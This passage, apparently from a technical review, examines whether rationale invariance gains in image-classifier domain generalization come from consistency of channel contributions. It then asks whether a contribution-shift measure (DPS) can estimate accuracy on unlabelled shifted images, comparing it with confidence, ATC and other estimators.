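Pulling contributions toward zero (shrinkage), without any reference pattern for the class, gives 1.1 points of the 2.1-point accuracy gain. Shrinkage gives 2.3 of the 2.7 points gained on OfficeHome and 1.4 of the 3.0 on PACS, but it lowers accuracy on DomainNet.

The variant with initial values still gave two thirds of the gain, even though its target had no learned preference for any channel. ImageNet's classes differ from those in these datasets, so the head must have been new and untrained when Chen and colleagues recorded the target. Starting weights are usually small, so this target probably lies near zero too.

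However, it would be wrong to conclude that half the gain has nothing to do with consistency. For the images of one class,

average of ‖R‖² = ‖R̄‖² + average of ‖R − R̄‖²

where R̄ is their exact mean. The penalty on the left, which pulls contributions to zero, therefore includes the consistency penalty as its last term. Conversely, a network can lower the consistency penalty by shrinking its contributions. The two penalties overlap too much for this comparison to separate their effects.

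Using DPS itself as the penalty would separate them better, because shrinkage doesn't lower it. No one seems to have tried this.

The remaining one-point gap between the zero target and the class mean is about three times the combined spread of the two results, so using the class mean probably helps. But its advantage is smaller when compared with other methods. SD, an earlier method that pulls logits towards zero, averages 60.4% on the same three datasets and achieves 84% of the full gain.

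*LFME* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested more penalties that act only on a network's output. One pulls the correct class's logit towards 1 and all the others towards 0. Another, label smoothing, trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct class.

| Training method | PACS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.8 | 38.8 |
| Label smoothing | 81.2 | 42.1 |
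| Logits pulled to 1 and 0 | 81.4 | 42.9 |
| Rationale invariance | 82.8 | 43.7 |

Training the logits toward 1 and 0 gives about half of rationale invariance's accuracy gain on PACS and over four fifths of it on TerraIncognita. This training makes the logits within a class more alike but doesn't directly constrain which channels produce them.

*LFME* attributes the improvement to networks using more kinds of evidence, rather than to consistency. Ordinary training pushes the correct logit up and the others down, which favours a few features that separate the classes very well. Limiting the logits lets the network also use features that several classes share. A network that recognizes dogs by their ears alone will fail on a sketch without clear ears, but one that also uses muzzles and legs may still succeed. If so, any increase in consistency could be a side effect.

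The main method in *LFME* trains a separate network on each domain and pulls the final network's logits towards the probabilities from these specialists. Its average accuracy on the five DomainBed datasets is 60.8%, slightly above the 60.3% for rationale invariance, and nearly all of the difference comes from TerraIncognita. The rationale invariance results in *LFME* match those from 2023 to the decimal, including the spreads, so they are probably from the same runs. Neither an independent replication nor results for vision transformers seem to have appeared by early October 2026. The published tests use ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, which are all convolutional.

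### Were the patterns more consistent on the unseen domain?

The experiments show that adding the penalty can raise accuracy on new domains. To attribute the gain to consistency, we also need to know whether the patterns on the unseen domain became more alike and whether that raised accuracy.

The main paper addresses this only with two-dimensional plots of the rationale tables. *Supplementary Material for Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds curves of the average squared distance to the class mean during training. The graph's scale tops out at 14 without the penalty and 1.75 with it, a factor of eight. The scales for features and logits shrink by factors of eight and ten.

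This confirms that the penalty lowers the quantity it targets, but shrinking activations could produce the same curves. If every activation fell to 35% of its former size, all three squared distances would fall to about an eighth of their former values, while every DPS stayed the same. The supplement gives neither cosine similarities nor the average size of the contributions, which would show whether the activations shrank in this way. It also doesn't plot the unseen domain separately.

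A plot of the tables after training includes the unseen domain, art paintings. With the penalty, images from different domains mix within each class. The plot uses t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours close but can distort larger distances, so it can't replace measuring how far the paintings lie from their class means.

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) found that many methods made representations similar across the training domains but not on unseen ones. Errors were lower when representations were also more similar on the unseen domains, which fits the idea behind rationale invariance. But in some cases similarity increased on every domain while the representations of the unseen domains got worse, which limited accuracy. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024) add that methods that match representations or gradients across domains usually lack guarantees or depend on strong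 assumptions.

A direct test would calculate DPS on the unseen domain for networks trained with and without the penalty. A lower DPS would not be enough on its own, because DPS and the loss use the same contributions. Testing several penalty strengths would be more informative. The supplement by Chen and colleagues already reports accuracy on PACS for five values of α.

| α | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
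|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 80.7 | 81.6 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 80.9 |

If consistency on the unseen domain drives accuracy, DPS there should fall until α reaches 0.1 and then rise. If DPS keeps falling at α = 1 while accuracy drops, the network has become more consistent but less accurate. It may have discarded useful differences between images, as the networks with compressed classes did when transferred to new classes.

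## Can the shift estimate the gap when new images have no labels?

Deng and colleagues need the correct label of every test image to calculate DPS, and anyone who has these labels can compute the gap directly. DPS, as they define it, therefore can't estimate the gap when new images have no labels.

### What the shift adds when labels are available

The loss on an image is a single number, but we can divide the shift among the channels. If u is the image's pattern and m the class-mean pattern, both scaled to unit length, then

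DPS = ½ Σ_k (u_k − m_k)²

In the earlier three-channel example, image B had the pattern (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the class mean was (0.8, 0.6, 0). The differences are −0.8 for ears, 0 for the muzzle and 0.8 for grass. Ears and grass each account for 0.32 of the 0.64 shift. The signs show that the ears contributed less than usual and the grass contributed more.

Deng and colleagues suggest future uses of DPS in locating faulty channels, diagnosing types of failure and giving early warning of poor generalization, but they test none of them. To test whether DPS can locate faulty channels, we could reset the most shifted channels of misclassified images to their training averages and check whether the loss falls further than when we reset randomly chosen channels.

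*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea in a method called PCX. For each training image in a class, PCX calculates how much each internal feature contributes to the class's score. It then fits one or more clusters to these contributions, and the centre of each cluster is a prototype. Subtracting a prototype from a new image's contributions shows which features the network used more or less than usual. In one photograph of a flamingo, water contributed more than usual and the colour red less. Using several prototypes allows for classes with more than one typical pattern, such as hens, which can be white, brown or black.

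Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether contributions reveal outliers better than activations do. They measured how well each kind of vector separated images of an animal class from images of related classes. For a ResNet, AUROC was 0.783 with Gradient × Input contributions and 0.608 with average activations. Contributions had a clearer advantage here than Deng and colleagues found when they correlated the two kinds of shift with the gap.

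The shift's most distinctive use is finding correct predictions that rest on unusual evidence, which are hard to detect from the loss. In another example from Dreyer and colleagues, VGG16 correctly recognized an ostrich behind a fence, but the fence contributed strongly to the prediction and features of the head's shape were missing. This doesn't show that such predictions are fragile. To test that, we could slightly damage many correctly classified images and check whether, at the same confidence, those with large shifts fail more often than those with small shifts.

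Of the uses of DPS, finding the classes that drift has the most direct evidence, because class-level DPS correlates with the class-level gap. But when labels are available, the class losses already rank the classes correctly. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) suggests a possible substitute when there are no labels. Classes that a network predicts more accurately tend to have output probabilities closer to their class centres, so a growing distance could be a reason to inspect a class.

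### Replacing the correct label with the predicted one

The obvious substitute for a missing label is the class that the network predicts, both for the contributions and for the reference. Suppose a network processes image B, which shows a dog. The network's weights for "cow" are 0 for ears, 1 for muzzles and 1 for grass. In training images of cows, the average contributions of these channels are in the ratio 0:5:8.

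| Class | Contributions (ears, muzzle, grass) | Logit | Probability | Cosine with class mean | DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (correct) | 0, 3, 4 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Cow (predicted) | 0, 3, 8 | 11 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The shift is 0.64 with the correct label but only 0.02 with the predicted one. The network classifies the dog as a cow with high confidence because the picture contains the usual evidence for a cow, which also makes the pattern look typical. Averaging the shift over both classes, weighted by their probabilities, raises it only to 0.03 because "dog" has almost no weight.

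For correct predictions, the predicted and correct labels are the same, so the repair changes the shift only for wrong predictions, which usually account for most of the gap. In the earlier invented test set, correct predictions had an average shift of 0.05 and wrong ones 0.50, so the overall average rose from 0.08 on clean images to 0.40 at low contrast. If the wrong predictions had an average shift of only 0.10 when measured with predicted labels, the overall average would rise from 0.05 to 0.09.

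Some errors would still stand out. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) describes a detector that mistook a window on a roof for a white car. PCX flagged the prediction as an outlier because the feature for the side windows of white vehicles contributed more than in the nearest prototype. This single example doesn't show how often PCX catches such mistakes.

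The number of errors that look typical probably depends on how many channels a class relies on. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, study the same products of weights and features as DPS and find that a few dominant contributions usually drive a prediction, so an unfamiliar image that triggers them can get a confident wrong label. Suppose an image gets its entire "cow" score from grass. The shift is 0.15 if the average cow pattern has the ratio 0 : 5 : 8, with grass last, but below 0.01 if the ratio is 0 : 1 : 8. Deng and colleagues also found that only a few channels contribute strongly, especially in GoogLeNet, so errors with small shifts could be a serious problem for DPS with predicted labels.

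Xu and Yang address this by capping large contributions during training, which forces the network to use more channels. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the average AUROC from 0.912 to 0.946 for detecting images from very different datasets. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the average rose only from 0.909 to 0.915. Capping might also make DPS with predicted labels more informative, but Xu and Yang didn't test that.

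### Results for similar measures

No one seems to have published a test of DPS with predicted labels as of early October 2026. The closest test is by Dreyer and colleagues, who used PCX to detect foreign images, which belong to none of the network's classes. They compared each image with a single prototype of its predicted class, using either distance or a likelihood that accounts for how the contributions normally vary together. The table gives AUROC averaged over three networks and four foreign datasets. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit.

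| Training dataset | Confidence | Energy | PCX distance | PCX likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 0.920 | 0.874 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.855 | 0.895 | 0.809 | 0.872 |
| ImageNet | 0.959 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.991 |

PCX distance is the most similar to DPS with predicted labels, although it doesn't remove the pattern's length. It beats confidence on two datasets but does worse on CIFAR-10. PCX likelihood beats confidence on all three, but energy beats it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its large lead over energy on CUB-200 comes mostly from one network, EfficientNet. Energy averages 0.957 over the other two networks, and PCX likelihood averages 0.985.

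These results don't show that PCX can estimate accuracy, because a photograph of a room has no correct class in a network trained on birds, whereas a domain shift produces errors among the known classes. Dreyer and colleagues also found foreign images that looked typical. VGG16 labelled one blurry picture "Windsor tie", and the picture's contributions resembled a prototype of that class because many training pictures of ties were blurry.

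*ShiftGuard* tested how well a simpler distance detects actual classification errors. For each CIFAR-10 test image, it measured how far the features lay from the average of the predicted class. AUROC for detecting errors was 0.822 for this distance and 0.923 for confidence. The distance does not weight features by their effect on the class, and the test used one network and only clean images. DPS could do better, but its AUROC would have to be about 0.1 higher than this distance's to match confidence.

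### Estimating accuracy without labels

Estimating how many errors there are is a different task from detecting individual ones. Without labels, any estimate needs assumptions, as *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) points out. Two test sets could contain the same photographs with different correct labels, and every label-free method would give both the same estimate. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the common assumption is covariate shift, in which the probability of each label for a given image stays the same.

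**Average confidence.** This method estimates accuracy by averaging the network's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class, over the new images. Confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give an estimate of 80%. The method assumes that the network is calibrated on the new images, meaning it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. Overconfident networks break this assumption. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reported that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a confidence of 91%.

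**Confidence thresholds.** Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs some labelled images from the training source. If the network classifies 93% of them correctly, ATC sets a confidence threshold that 93% of them exceed. If 80% of the new images exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 80%. The confidences don't have to be calibrated, but the share of images above the threshold has to match the accuracy in the new domain too.

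Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that proposed DPS, compared ATC with true accuracy on 95 damaged versions of ImageNet in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*. A straight line explained 98% of the variance for DenseNet but only 41% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. On the tissue images of Camelyon17, ATC had a rank correlation of 0.11 with the accuracy of 45 networks, so it was almost useless for choosing among them.

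Average confidence can also stay high when a network starts giving every image the same label. If a network with ten equally common classes labels every image "dog" with complete confidence, its average confidence is 1 but its accuracy is only 10%. Deng, Tu and colleagues therefore recommend the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of a table with one row of probabilities per image. After scaling, it is 0.32 for this network and 1 for a network that is just as confident but spreads its predictions evenly over the ten classes. Across their four groups of test sets, the nuclear norm explained 98% of the variance in accuracy on average, compared with 89% for ATC. It becomes less reliable when some classes are much rarer than others, because uneven predictions may then be correct.

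**Agreement between models.** Engineers can train two networks identically except for their random starting weights, then use the share of images on which the networks agree as the estimated accuracy. This assumes that the two networks disagree about as often as a single network is wrong. If both learned to associate grass with cows, they could both label every dog on a lawn a cow, and the estimate would be far too high.

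**Distance from the training activations.** Other methods summarize how far the new images' features lie from those of the training images. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes how researchers pair such summaries with the true accuracy on labelled test sets and train a second model to predict accuracy from the summaries. This assumes that the relation between distance and accuracy will hold for the next shift, but Deng, Tu and colleagues note that it is often inconsistent. Benign drift is one possible reason.

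In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several estimators, including their own, FRAP, on 18 groups of shifted images. FRAP compares a classifier's predictions with a blend of those predictions and the predictions of CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions. COTT, another of the estimators, extends confidence thresholds by also using the expected class proportions. The table gives the average absolute error of the estimates in percentage points.

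| Method | All 18 groups | Digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10, natural shifts | ImageNet, natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.30 | 1.97 | 11.54 | 5.81 |
| ATC | 8.45 | 10.27 | 12.00 | 2.45 |
| Agreement | 14.87 | 25.05 | 7.04 | 6.27 |
| COTT | 6.72 | 13.81 | 11.96 | 1.91 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 | 12.42 | 2.14 | 2.16 |

Average confidence has nearly twice the error of FRAP overall, but it is by far the best of these five methods on digits. It is unclear how much of FRAP's accuracy comes from CLIP's knowledge. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the average error was 8.10 points, still slightly lower than ATC's.

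Labelling even a few images can give a more accurate estimate than any of these methods. If the true accuracy is 90%, the accuracy measured on 100 randomly chosen images is off by about 2.4 points on average. If the true accuracy is 50%, it is off by about 4 points. A label-free estimator is therefore most useful when labelling is impossible or too slow, or when the images change so often that someone would have to keep labelling new samples.

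### Comparing predicted-label DPS with confidence

A fair test would compare DPS, computed from predicted labels, with confidence on the same networks and shifted images. It would estimate accuracy from both with ATC's procedure, which works for either measure. If a network correctly classifies 93% of held-back images from the training source, we would set the DPS threshold so that 93% of those images have a smaller shift. If 70% of the new images have a shift below that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 70%. We could then compare the errors of the two estimates in percentage points. A correlation between DPS and accuracy would not be enough on its own, because converting DPS into accuracy would still require labelled images from other shifted datasets.

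The test should include cases where confidence is known to fail, such as ConvNeXt on damaged ImageNet images and the networks trained on Camelyon17. It should also cover several kinds of shift, since Kalita and Singh cite a medical imaging benchmark where no confidence score was best in every setting.

Even if DPS is worse than confidence alone, it could be useful combined with it. Shin and Kim show how to test this. They combined confidence with feature distance and chose every setting using only images from the training source. On their main measure of error detection, the combination matched or beat confidence in 382 of 385 pairings of a network and a shift. The gains were largest where confidence was weakest. For example, AUROC rose by 0.42 percentage points in one version of a vision transformer and by 0.08 in another version whose confidence was more reliable. The most informative images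 for testing DPS this way would be those with a confidence above, say, 0.95. The errors among them would include image B.

The same experiment should also calculate DPS with the correct labels. If that version tracks the gap closely, but adding the predicted-label version to confidence does not improve the estimate of the gap, then the information DPS needs to detect errors comes from the correct labels, which are unavailable for new images.
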